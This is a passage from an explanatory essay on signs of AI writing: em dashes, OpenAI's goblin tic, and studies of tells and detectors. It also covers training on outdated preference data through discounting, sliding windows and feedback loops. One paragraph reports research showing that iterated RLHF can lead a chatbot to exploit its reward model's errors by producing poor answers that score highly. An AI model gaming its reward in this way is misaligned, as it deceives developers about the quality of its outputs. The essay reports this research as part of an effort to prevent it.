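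The experiment provides little evidence about changing tastes. The users' preference moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round and favoured aeroplanes from the start, so a fixed preference would probably have given much the same result. With the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose, the mathematical guarantee applies only if the chosen images make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, but they made up 10%. Reference data can evidently help at a smaller share of the training data than the guarantee requires, but the theory doesn't show how much a developer needs.

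Both reactions could occur in the same person, who might grow fond of a phrase until they recognize it as a chatbot's and then turn against it. They could also occur in different people. Suppose a is 0.9 for everyone, but half of a chatbot's users react against ornate prose (b = 1.5) and the other half grow to like it (b = −0.5). The average b is 0.5, so if the developer trains on everyone's preferences, the text will settle at an ornateness of 0.6. At that level, the first half want completely plain prose and the second half want 1.2. Their average preference stays at 0.6, although that level suits neither group.

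## What happened when developers removed the known signs

Complaints about a chatbot's style are usually about something specific, such as a punctuation mark or a word it uses often. A developer can remove that one feature, whereas the developer in the feedback model could only make all of the prose plainer or more ornate. Removing the feature will satisfy readers who disliked the feature itself, but those who disliked the impression that a machine was writing may soon get it again from another feature of the chatbot's style.

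### How OpenAI got rid of the goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar with them, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Both words had become more common, "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming. OpenAI connected them to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 had used the words even more.

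OpenAI then retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered training data that contained their names. Retiring the personality in mid-March 2026 made goblins rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction for Codex, its programming tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that the model was told never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This was much broader than the fault, since it also covered frogs, and OpenAI's own search of the training data had found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI also published a command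 for users who wanted the creatures back.

Mentions of goblins were fairly easy to correct, because hardly any answer needs them and OpenAI could trace them to a single reward. Even so, the correction took several months and at least two model versions. OpenAI explains the cause but gives no figures for models trained after the changes, so its account is weaker evidence of how well the correction worked.

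### A setting for em dashes

The em dash is harder to correct because it is ordinary punctuation and there is no agreed explanation for its overuse. Lamba's *The Optionality Trap* collects several theories, including that models may have learned the habit from digitized older books or from the formatting conventions of web text. None of these theories has evidence as direct as OpenAI's audit of the goblin reward.

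For a long time, users could not reliably stop chatbots from using em dashes, even by asking. McGill University describes one writer's failed attempts with ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and cites an estimate that GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as people do in standard essays. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions, which apply to all of a user's conversations. According to Engadget, ChatGPT had previously ignored such instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes Altman calling the change a "small-but-happy win".

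The announcement was about what users could ask for, and the default style still used em dashes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published the same month, includes sample answers to demonstrate the new model's tone, and several contain em dashes. It also says that people's style preferences vary, even from one conversation to the next, and lists eight preset styles.

A setting for dashes can suit users with opposite tastes, which no single default could do. But the person who receives a user's email doesn't get to choose the setting, and a user who wants to pass off a chatbot's draft as their own has a particularly good reason to turn dashes off.

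OpenAI has also changed the default style. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 March 2026 reduced caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Another update 13 days later reduced teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May, OpenAI cut back on overly long answers and bullet points.

At least one of the teasers was older than the complaints about it, so we can't conclude that each correction produced the next tic. In the sample answers from November 2025, both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 already offer further help with "If you want". Users may have started complaining about the teasers only when worse habits had gone.

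### Fewer famous signs and thousands of others

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) looked for signs of AI writing that remained after developers removed the known ones. It compared 10,000 articles that people wrote before ChatGPT's release with 90,000 by nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each of which wrote about the same 10,000 topics. If the topics had differed, a model that wrote more about business would have seemed to overuse business vocabulary.

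Druck counted a word or a two- or three-word phrase as a tell if a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers, after adjusting for the amount of text and excluding rare expressions. Patterns with gaps, such as "less like a … and more like", also counted. Druck works for Graphite, a digital marketing agency with a commercial interest in how readers perceive AI-written articles. The agency has published the articles and the counts, so others can check them.

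Across the three companies' model families, the average strength of 11 well-known signs of AI writing fell by 21% to 50%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. It also used words associated with AI, such as "delve" and "landscape", less often than they did.

Astra still had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra did, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol did. Astra also used corrective phrases, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as people did.

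An update on 1 October, also published as Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives some of the underlying figures:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes, compared with people | About the same | About 99% fewer | 88% fewer |
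| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | About 3,700 |
| Difference from human word use (lower is closer) | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Score for mannered prose (people: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

Opus 5.5 used only about one em dash per 67,000 words. It used "is genuinely" 1/26 as often as Opus 5, but "can help you" eight times as often. It also used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers.

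Claude has gained fewer new habits than it has lost. Opus 4 had 3,746 tells, and the number has fallen by about a third since then. Opus 5.5's overall word choice is also closer to people's than Opus 5's is, but among OpenAI's models, Astra's is further from people's than Sol's is.

The number of tells is also a poor measure of how much the writing bothers readers. A phrase used at twice the human rate counts as much as one used at a hundred times the human rate, and overlapping phrases count separately. Some expressions may also have become more common in human writing since ChatGPT's release, which a comparison with older articles would not show. Opus 5.5 uses "looking ahead the" 40 times as often as people did, but few readers are likely to notice it, so it is a tell but probably not a socially marked feature. The scores for mannered prose, meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct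 statement, are even weaker evidence because Claude Opus 5 assigned them.

Druck told Franzen that the study doesn't measure the quality of the writing, and nobody appears to have asked readers whether they prefer the newer articles. Druck guesses that developers test for well-known signs of AI writing and try to remove them, but no one can tell from the counts why a phrase became rarer. Graphite does not appear to have published figures for later models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the two that OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

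### Why one habit can replace another

A model that can no longer use a phrase may use others for the same purpose. Suppose people correct an imagined misunderstanding in 1 sentence out of 1,000 and a model does so in 12, using "not just", "rather than" and "not simply" four times each. A developer bans "not just", the most notorious of the three, but doesn't train the model to make fewer corrections, and the model then uses each of the other two phrases six times. It still makes corrections at 12 times the human rate, and the two remaining phrases are 50% more common than before.

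Zamaraeva and colleagues report this kind of shift in revisions, from "rather than" to "X, not Y". To prevent it, the developer would have to teach the model to make fewer unnecessary corrections. That is harder than banning a phrase, because a simple program can detect "not just" but not whether the reader needed the correction.

Other new tells have no obvious connection with the ones that disappeared. The phrase "can help you" serves a different purpose from an em dash, and it may have become common because of an unrelated change in training. Comparing finished models shows that one habit grew while another shrank, but not that removing the old habit caused the new one.

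### A style that outlasts its best-known signs

Other models can still identify the newest models from their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed several models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including those by two models released after it.

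It was much worse at identifying versions. It never identified the exact model for text from the 24 models released in 2026, and tended to name an older model from the same company instead. This suggests that much of a company's style carries over from one version to the next, even as individual words change.

The models' explanations for their answers describe some of these habits. GPT models hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence. Gemini models use many adjectives and intensifiers, while Claude models treat opposing views charitably and end quietly. Banning a word would not remove most of these habits, and some of them are good. If readers learned to recognize Claude by its fairness to opposing views, they might start to suspect fair-minded people of using AI to write.

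Writing habits may also pass from one company's models to another's. The strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, and identified the same dry wit in both. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's answers, and Desai and colleagues consider their results consistent with that. If the accusation is true, a habit could remain in other companies' models after the original developer had removed it from its own.

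### Experts who came to prefer the machine

Developers can also replace a model's habits with those of a particular writer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and asked them for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the style. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

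The same 28 experts and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. Experts never judged their own work.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share choosing it | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
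| Experts, closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, better writing | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. These ratios make the preference look stronger than it was, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. When experts chose the fine-tuned model's writing 58% of the time, the odds were 58 to 42, or 1.38, so the odds ratio was 1.38 squared, or about 1.9. The table's shares for prompted AI follow from the ratios in the same way.

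Fine-tuning also made the passages much harder to detect. Pangram, the commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human-written ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, but general readers did not penalize them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the relationship between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, so a developer who removed only the clichés would probably leave most of what the experts disliked. In UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says the experts also objected to over-explained emotions and to smoothness that did not feel earned.

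The results fit two explanations. Experts may have recognized the prompted passages as AI writing and marked them down for it, or they may have found them badly written. Fine-tuning would have helped in either case. But the experiment does count against the idea that experts can recognize any AI text and will dislike it for that reason. When the text had no label and none of the usual signs, they chose the AI writing slightly more often than that of trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that they cannot say whether experts would still prefer it if told that it was written by AI.

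The experiment also does not show that the experts changed their preference because the signs of AI writing were gone. Fine-tuning removed the model's usual habits and taught it an author's rhythms and vocabulary at the same time. The two sets of passages also came from different models and partly different authors.

Imitating many authors may keep new signs of AI from replacing the old ones, at least for a while. People learn a sign by seeing it repeatedly in text from a chatbot that millions use, and thirty models with thirty different styles share few signs for them to learn. But if a company made one of these models its default chatbot, the favourite phrases of the author it imitates could become the next signs of AI, and readers might then accuse that author of sounding like a chatbot.

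### The case for removal

The argument for removing well-known signs has three premises:

1. Readers like a text less when it contains the feature, because they recognize it as a sign of AI or have seen it too often.
2. The feature only clutters the text, so nothing useful is lost without it.
3. Developers can remove it without putting something equally unwelcome in its place.

The first premise is true of only some readers. Arena voters still reward bold type, and general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study preferred prompted AI writing to trained writers' work, even though a detector could easily identify the AI writing. Only people who have noticed a feature complain about it, so a company that removes it for everybody may be taking it away from a larger group who liked it or never noticed it.

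The second premise holds for stray goblins but is doubtful for dashes. Lamba cites Maria Sukhareva's argument, based on token counts, that an em dash can be the shortest way to link two clauses and that removing it often makes the sentence longer. "Rather than" is often useful too, since A1 found only about one in nine of its uses in 2026 papers annoying. If a feature is overused, the remedy is to use it less often. Opus 5 already used em dashes at about the human rate, so clutter cannot explain why its successor should avoid them almost entirely. A developer might still want that if readers now take any dash as a possible sign of AI writing.

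Graphite's counts are evidence against the third premise, but a defender of removal could reply that a new tell does little harm until readers notice it. "Delve" had been appearing in ChatGPT's answers for many months before Graham's post, so a developer who changed the model's habits often enough might stay ahead of its readers. Frequent changes would reduce suspicion but wouldn't help with phrases that are annoying in themselves, and staying ahead may become harder as readers get used to looking for tells.

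### Hidden authorship

Removal can also take something away from readers. The objection runs as follows:

1. Many readers care whether a person wrote what they are reading.
2. Known signs help them to find out.
3. If developers remove the signs and nobody discloses the use of AI, readers lose that help.

The experiments with labels support the first premise for stories and personal letters, but the premise is weak for answers that only the chatbot's user reads.

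The second premise is weaker than it looks. Untrained readers generally performed near chance at recognizing AI text even when models had their well-known habits, so removing those habits can't lower their accuracy much. Experienced readers were good at recognizing it, so their accuracy could fall further.

Readers can now also use software to detect AI writing. Desai and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. A reader who pastes a text into a chatbot can get a better answer than by looking for dashes. But most people won't check every email, and the passages from models fine-tuned on one author show that some AI writing can escape a good detector.

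Readers would learn more from disclosure than from any stylistic habit, and Dhillon calls for clear disclosure requirements in the interview with UMSI News. But a developer can't force the sender of an email to keep a label, and the authorship penalty gives the sender a reason to delete it. A habit that runs through the whole text takes more work to remove, which is perhaps the best argument for developers to leave it in. That argument doesn't apply well to em dashes, because ChatGPT users have been able to ban them since November 2025.

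### Suspicion of people

Another objection is that readers may keep suspecting a feature after models have dropped it, and nearly everyone they suspect will then be someone who did not use a chatbot. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, 50 from a chatbot and 45 from people contained an em dash. If the chatbot stops using dashes, only the 45 remain, and a reader who still treats a dash as proof of AI will be wrong about all of them. Before the change, that reader would have been wrong about 47% of the emails with dashes.

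Druck told Franzen that public perceptions could lag behind new models in this way. He offered two anecdotes, one about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide, and one about a writer at Graphite who joked about adding imperfections to avoid looking like AI. Suspicion can have more serious consequences. Desai and colleagues recount that in May 2026, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of writing the story with AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether the accusation was true, and many people mocked the magazine for it. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

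Yet removing the dash from chatbots does not put more people under suspicion for using it. Readers already suspected the 45 senders while the chatbot used dashes, and the senders would benefit once readers learned that it had stopped. People who like em dashes therefore have a lot to gain from models that avoid them. If models kept overusing the dash, readers would still see it as a sign of AI writing, and some writers would stop using it.

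The greater risk to human writers comes from whatever replaces a known sign. Opus 5.5 uses "thoughtful" 9 times as often as people did before ChatGPT, "steady" 11 times as often and "in practice" 7 times as often. All three are ordinary English, and people who already use them have no more reason to expect suspicion than Nigerians had when they wrote "delve".

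## Training on preference data that has aged

Banning a phrase doesn't change the preference data the chatbot may have learned it from. If a developer later retrains on the same data, the phrase can come back. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give old judgements, which depends partly on why people's judgements have changed.

### One score for two periods

Suppose raters compare ornate answers with plain ones in two equally large batches, two years apart, and the share choosing the ornate answer falls from 65% to 35%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a share p to a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)), so the ornate answer leads by 0.62 in the old batch and trails by 0.62 in the new one. A standard reward model does not use the dates, so it learns a difference of zero from the pooled share of 50%, as in the earlier example with 60% and 40%.

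If each old pair counts a quarter as much as a new one, the share becomes

(0.25 × 65% + 35%) / 1.25 = 41%

and the difference in score is about −0.36. That is still too close to zero, but it has the right sign, which matters more when β is small. Take a chatbot that starts with ornate prose in 5% of its answers, and a β of 0.1. If training reaches its ideal end point, the pooled data leave the figure at 5%, while the weighted data cut it to about 0.1%.

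The same weight would fail if the old batch were nine times as large as the new one, because the weighted share would then be 56% and training would still favour ornate prose. The penalty that keeps a chatbot near its reference model doesn't solve this either, because it limits how far the chatbot can move without repairing a stale reward (*Controllable AI*, 2026).

Reward models in commercial use predict later choices poorly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers retrained its reward model on successive dated batches of data. The reward models correctly predicted roughly 55–60% of choices in later batches of one type of chat data and 50–55% in another, where guessing would get 50%. These figures don't necessarily mean that tastes changed, because if raters split 65 to 35 between two responses, even a perfect model would predict only 65% of their choices.

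Preference data can also become outdated because the chatbot's answers change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses reward models that learn from the starting model's answers but then have to score a chatbot that writes less and less like that model. The remedy is to retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that resemble what the chatbot writes now. This corrects for the change in answers, but an old judgment of an answer that is still typical keeps its full weight even if people would now reverse it.

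### How non-stationary DPO works

Son and colleagues address changing taste directly with a method they call non-stationary DPO. It works as follows:

1. Each record contains a date t as well as the prompt, the winner and the loser.
2. The score of an answer can differ from one date to the next, so the probability that A beats B at time t is σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).
3. The developer wants the scores for the present, T, and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1.
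4. Training then minimizes the total loss, as in ordinary DPO.

With a γ of 0.95, a pair from the latest step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier has about half that, and one from 50 steps earlier has about 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which doesn't require preferences to change in any particular way. They can jump or drift, as long as all the changes between one step and the next add up to no more than a known limit, B. The proof also assumes a simple kind of model, some data from every step, and a reference model that already produces a suitable range of answers. If d is the number of parameters, the developer should set

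γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

The trained model then falls short of the best model for present preferences by at most on the order of d × √B / n^(1/4), where n is the number of pairs. For methods that assume fixed preferences, the bound has n^(1/2) instead. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times when preferences don't change.

The proof also assumes that n grows in step with time. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, B grows as fast as n, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The guarantee is useful only if change slows down or stops.

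Son and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 artificial choices spread over 100 steps. The preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, changed gradually during the second, and stayed fixed again during the last. The formula gives a γ of about 0.94 for this case, but the exact value hardly mattered, since accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

They then trained Llama 2 on three sets of data with simulated changes:

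- **National opinion.** The labels moved gradually from American answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted over 60% of present choices correctly, compared with around 55% for standard methods.
- **A sudden switch.** One reward model labelled the UltraFeedback pairs before a certain date and another labelled them afterwards. When the switch was recent and reversed nearly all the labels, discounting raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. It made little difference when 70% of the labels or fewer changed.
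- **Helpfulness to safety.** When the labels moved gradually from one standard to the other, discounting gained more than 10 points.

When nothing changed, the method did as well as ordinary DPO.

A change in taste for one feature of style would reverse far fewer than 70% of the labels. Overall accuracy might hardly fall, even if the reward model still scored responses higher for using a word that most people had come to dislike, so a developer would have to check the feature separately.

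In the helpfulness and safety tests, Son and colleagues also chose γ using the date of the change, which a company wouldn't know. They measured how well the trained models ranked pairs, not whether people liked the text. The simulated preferences changed on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

### Windows, alarms and dates

A simpler remedy is a sliding window, which drops every pair older than a certain age. It assumes that each judgement expires all at once. In the artificial test, a window of 33 steps worked best, which was exactly the period since preferences had settled. A window of 10 steps slowed learning, while longer windows included contradictory choices.

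A developer could instead watch for a sudden change in preferences and restart when one occurs. Researchers have studied this with "dueling bandits", systems that repeatedly offer two options, record which one wins, and try to find the best. One method in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) requires the number of changes in advance and can miss small ones. Gradual drift is harder to handle. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves guarantees in which the average loss per round shrinks more slowly when preferences vary continuously than when they jump a fixed number of times.

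*ANACONDA* (2022) aims to work without knowing in advance how much preferences will change. It also points out that many changes don't matter, because the best option stays the best. That is less true of chatbots, where the size of the majority also affects training. If the share of raters who prefer ornate answers falls from 65% to 55%, a majority still prefers them, but with a β of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the model giving one by about 7 instead of almost 500.

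Another option is to give the model the date. Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt, but it made no meaningful difference. One difficulty is that a developer needs predictions for a date that isn't in the data. A model that extended a straight line from +0.62 to −0.62 would reach −1.86 and predict that only 14% will choose the ornate answer next time, but the trend might not continue.

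A reward model could also work out current preferences from a few recent choices without retraining, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes. Choices alone are not enough when the new preferences differ from any in training. Adding the time each person took to choose solves this problem in theory, probably because a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

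If no new data exist yet, a developer can only hedge against a change in taste. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) does this with versions of DPO that optimize for the worst case among preferences close to those in the data. If the share of readers who prefer one style could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, the safest prediction would be 50%, the same prediction that pooled data would give. Hedging can stop a developer from relying too heavily on old choices, but it can't show which way taste has moved.

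### Modelling the rater

Dates matter only because raters change over time. If what changes is their familiarity with AI writing, a reward model could use familiarity as an input. In the earlier example of changing raters, the share of choices favoring the ornate answer fell from 65% to 35%. If newcomers choose that answer 70% of the time and experienced users 30%, the fall means that newcomers went from seven eighths of the raters to one eighth. The old choices are still valid for newcomers, and a developer could keep them all.

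This assumes that familiarity causes the difference. Experienced users may also be younger or use chatbots for different tasks. Someone who learned to spot "delve" in 2024 may also not recognize the signs of a newer model's writing. Nobody appears to have trained a reward model with this input.

Per-user preferences go further and give each person their own scores. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps a memory of what each user wants and updates it after feedback. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested such learners by redrawing every simulated user's tastes halfway through. One learner that kept exploring managed to adapt, unlike those that relied on memory.

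*PEARL* (2026) is designed for cases where only some users' preferences change. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users reversed over three rounds and then settled. PEARL explored during those rounds. Because the preferences then stayed stable, the exploration helped it overtake a simpler method in the fourth round and finish 3.6 points ahead in the tenth.

A single person's choices are also noisy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same question 6–20% of the time on average. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others seemed to vary at random. If a reversal is random, giving the latest answer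 more weight only discards information. Noise tends to cancel out in a large pool of raters, but a per-user model may be trained on only a few dozen choices.

### Writing the style down

A company can also replace learned preferences with written rules, such as "use plain words". It can change a rule in an afternoon, and a rule can cover things that raters judge badly, such as repetition across many answers. But this approach depends on the rule writers knowing what readers want and noticing when that changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that fixing any set of values or desired behaviours means assuming that people's preferences won't change. An outdated rule can be worse than outdated data because new votes don't gradually outweigh it.

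Rules can also be too broad, like OpenAI's ban on mentioning creatures, or so narrow that the chatbot uses another phrase for the same purpose. Rules suit features that are easy to define and that almost nobody would miss if they were removed.

### When the chatbot caused the change

Discounting assumes that preferences change on their own, whatever the chatbot does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models that influence the data on which developers later retrain them. For choices between two options, one of his examples amounts to

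new log-odds = s + k × current score

Here s is the stable signal, the part of people's preference that doesn't depend on the model, and k is the strength of their reaction. If k is negative, people turn against whatever the model favours.

Suppose s is 0.62 and k is −2. At first, the chatbot has no leaning towards ornate prose, and 65% of raters choose the ornate answer. The developer trains on their choices, so the score rises to 0.62. In the next batch, the log-odds are 0.62 − 2 × 0.62 = −0.62, and 35% choose the ornate answer. These are the same two batches as before, but this time the developer's training caused the fall.

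The table shows what happens after another retraining. In the column for fashion, taste has changed once and then stays put.

| Data used | Share the reward model predicts | Actual share next time, if fashion caused the fall | Actual share next time, if the chatbot caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both batches equally | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Old batch at a quarter of the weight | 41% | 35% | 79% |
| New batch only | 35% | 35% | 86% |

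Training on the new batch alone gives the right estimate if fashion caused the fall, but the worst one if the chatbot caused it. In that case, pooling comes closest to the resting point, where the reward model predicts that 55% of raters will choose the ornate answer and 55% do. Discounting the older data can still reach that point over several versions if those data keep enough weight, but a quarter is too little in this example.

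The other remedies do no better if they discard older data. Training on a short window amounts to using only the new batch. Starting over whenever an alarm detects a sudden change would discard the evidence of what people wanted before each backlash. Extending the trend would be worse than either, because the chatbot would avoid ornate prose so strongly that 99% of raters would choose ornate prose next time.

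Per-user training can even cause swings in style that averaging across users had prevented. In the earlier example of a divided public, half of the users reacted against ornate prose and half grew to like it, so a shared chatbot's style stabilized. If each half had its own chatbot and the developer used only the newest data, the chatbot for users who reacted against ornate prose would alternate between ornate and plain prose forever.

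A reward model that included readers' familiarity with a style would have the best chance of breaking the cycle, because it could estimate what people will want after using the next version for a while. It would need the old batch of preference data, which records the choices of people who had not yet read much ornate prose. A written rule also breaks the cycle, since raters' votes don't change it. The rule could even keep the chatbot's prose less ornate than raters ask for, which made readers happier in the long run in the earlier model of ornate prose, but someone would have to know how ornate the prose should be.

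Hardt shows how a developer could find k. The scores in the example went from 0 to 0.62 and then to −0.62. The second change is −2 times the first, so k is −2, and the developer could go directly to the resting score, s / (1 − k), or 0.21. However, this works only if nothing else changed. A change in fashion could have produced the same three scores, and no method can distinguish the two explanations using only the dates and the choices.

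A penalty on large scores can help even when k is unknown. In Hardt's analysis of models trained on squared error, a penalty that divided each new score by 3 would make this example settle at 0.12, which is below 0.21 but has the correct sign.

The chatbot can also distort its own training data even when nobody's taste changes. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that repeated training can lead a chatbot to exploit its reward model's errors by producing poor answers that score highly. Feedback on those answers then reinforces the errors. In tests with a small Llama model, Gauthier and colleagues prevented this by making training account for the chatbot's influence on the next reward model. Their correction doesn't cover the chatbot's influence on readers, and extending it to do so would require an estimate of k.

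### What a developer loses with the old data

Old preference data contain much more than raters' taste in words. A rater who rejected an answer in 2023 because it gave the wrong dose of a medicine would probably reject it today. Giving older data less weight discounts that judgement as much as it discounts a preference for the word "delve".

With a γ of 0.95, 100 equal steps of data are only about as informative as 39 unweighted ones, so margins of error grow by a factor of about 1.6. This loss of precision is reasonable when it removes outdated votes on style, but it has no benefit for judgements that haven't aged.

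Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how discarding old data affects training when preferences stay the same. They put a small chatbot through four rounds of training, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. In each round, they trained the chatbot's reward model on the newest batch of data, a sample of all batches, or all the data. The chatbot trained using all the data scored highest with the larger model. Using the sample, which kept the amount of data constant, was only slightly better than using the newest batch, so the advantage seems to have come mainly from having more data.

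Old data can also limit how far a model drifts when people grow fond of whatever it produces. In the aeroplane experiment by Wei and colleagues, the share of aeroplane images levelled off at around 50% when fixed reference images made up half of the training data.

A developer might avoid the choice between keeping and discarding by splitting the score in two:

score = content(prompt, answer) + Σ weight(date) × style feature

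The content part would learn from every pair, while the weights for features such as dashes or ornate words would follow recent choices. Arenas already separate a model's strength from its style in a similar way. The split would fail for a phrase like "rather than", which can draw a real distinction in one sentence but be clutter in another. Earlier raters may also have mistaken polish for accuracy, so their judgements of content may partly reflect the old taste in style. Some judgements of accuracy also go out of date because facts change.

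A developer can also continue training the existing model on new pairs alone, instead of retraining on a mixture. The old judgements then affect the model only through what it has already learned. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) cites work in which such training made models lose earlier behaviour, but also larger studies in which the loss was often moderate and depended on the task.

Even if a model forgot nothing, training would still have to resolve conflicts between old and new preferences. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists several decisions this involves, including how far new data should override old and whether safety constraints should take priority over newer preferences. A company could sensibly use recent votes to decide how many dashes its chatbot uses, without letting them weaken the chatbot's warnings about medicines.

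*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at one point in time. Son and colleagues openly choose present preferences, and acknowledge that people who use the model later will get one that fits past preferences.

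## How to collect feedback when preferences move

A record of which responses people preferred and when can't show why their choices changed, so a developer would have to collect feedback in a way that separates the possible causes. Researchers have used most of the methods described here separately, but no published study appears to have combined them to track a feature of chatbot style.

### Asking about the same answers every few months

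Suppose a company wants to know whether people are turning against "delve". Every three months, it asks raters to compare the same pairs of answers to the same prompts, and it records the date of each judgement. Because the texts stay the same, newer models and harder prompts cannot explain a change in the results. Chen and colleagues recommend fixed pairs as a stricter standard than frozen models, which still receive new prompts.

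Some pairs should come from old preference data, to show how many of the original judgements people would still make. Others should be minimal pairs, such as one version with "delve into" and one with "look into". For comparison, the company also needs minimal pairs for a chatbot habit that few readers have noticed, and for an equally ornate word that chatbots don't overuse. If raters turn against "delve" but not the other ornate word, a general fashion for plain prose is probably not the cause.

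The mix of pairs should stay the same too. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some sentences from 2019 in their second batch because a category's share of a sample can affect how readily people apply a label to it.

Raters should say every time which answer is better and, separately, whether each one is good enough, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In the arena, a voter who rejects both answers leaves no record of which was better.

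Each round should include both returning and new raters. Returning raters show whether the same people have changed their minds, but taking part in the study can itself change their views. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who became more critical of chatbots because the repeated questionnaires made her notice how readily chatbots agreed with her. If returning raters come to dislike "delve" but new raters with similar experience of chatbots do not, the study is probably the cause.

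The company should wait until the end of the session to ask raters who they think wrote the texts, because the question can make raters suspicious, and those who have heard it once may expect it again. It should never ask some of the raters. The company should also wait until the end to ask how much AI text raters read and which chatbots they use. An open question about how they recognize AI writing can show whether they know "delve" as a sign without teaching it to them.

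Finally, some early pairs should reappear later in the session without warning, as in the "rather than" study. Raters will change some of their choices at random. If they switch away from "delve" in 12 of 100 repeated pairs and towards it in another 12, they are just inconsistent. If the figures are 20 and 4, the task is probably making them tired of the word.

### What each explanation predicts

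Suppose raters chose the version with "delve" 55% of the time in the first round and 50% two years later. The possible causes should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Choice of the version with "delve" | Answers rated good enough | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
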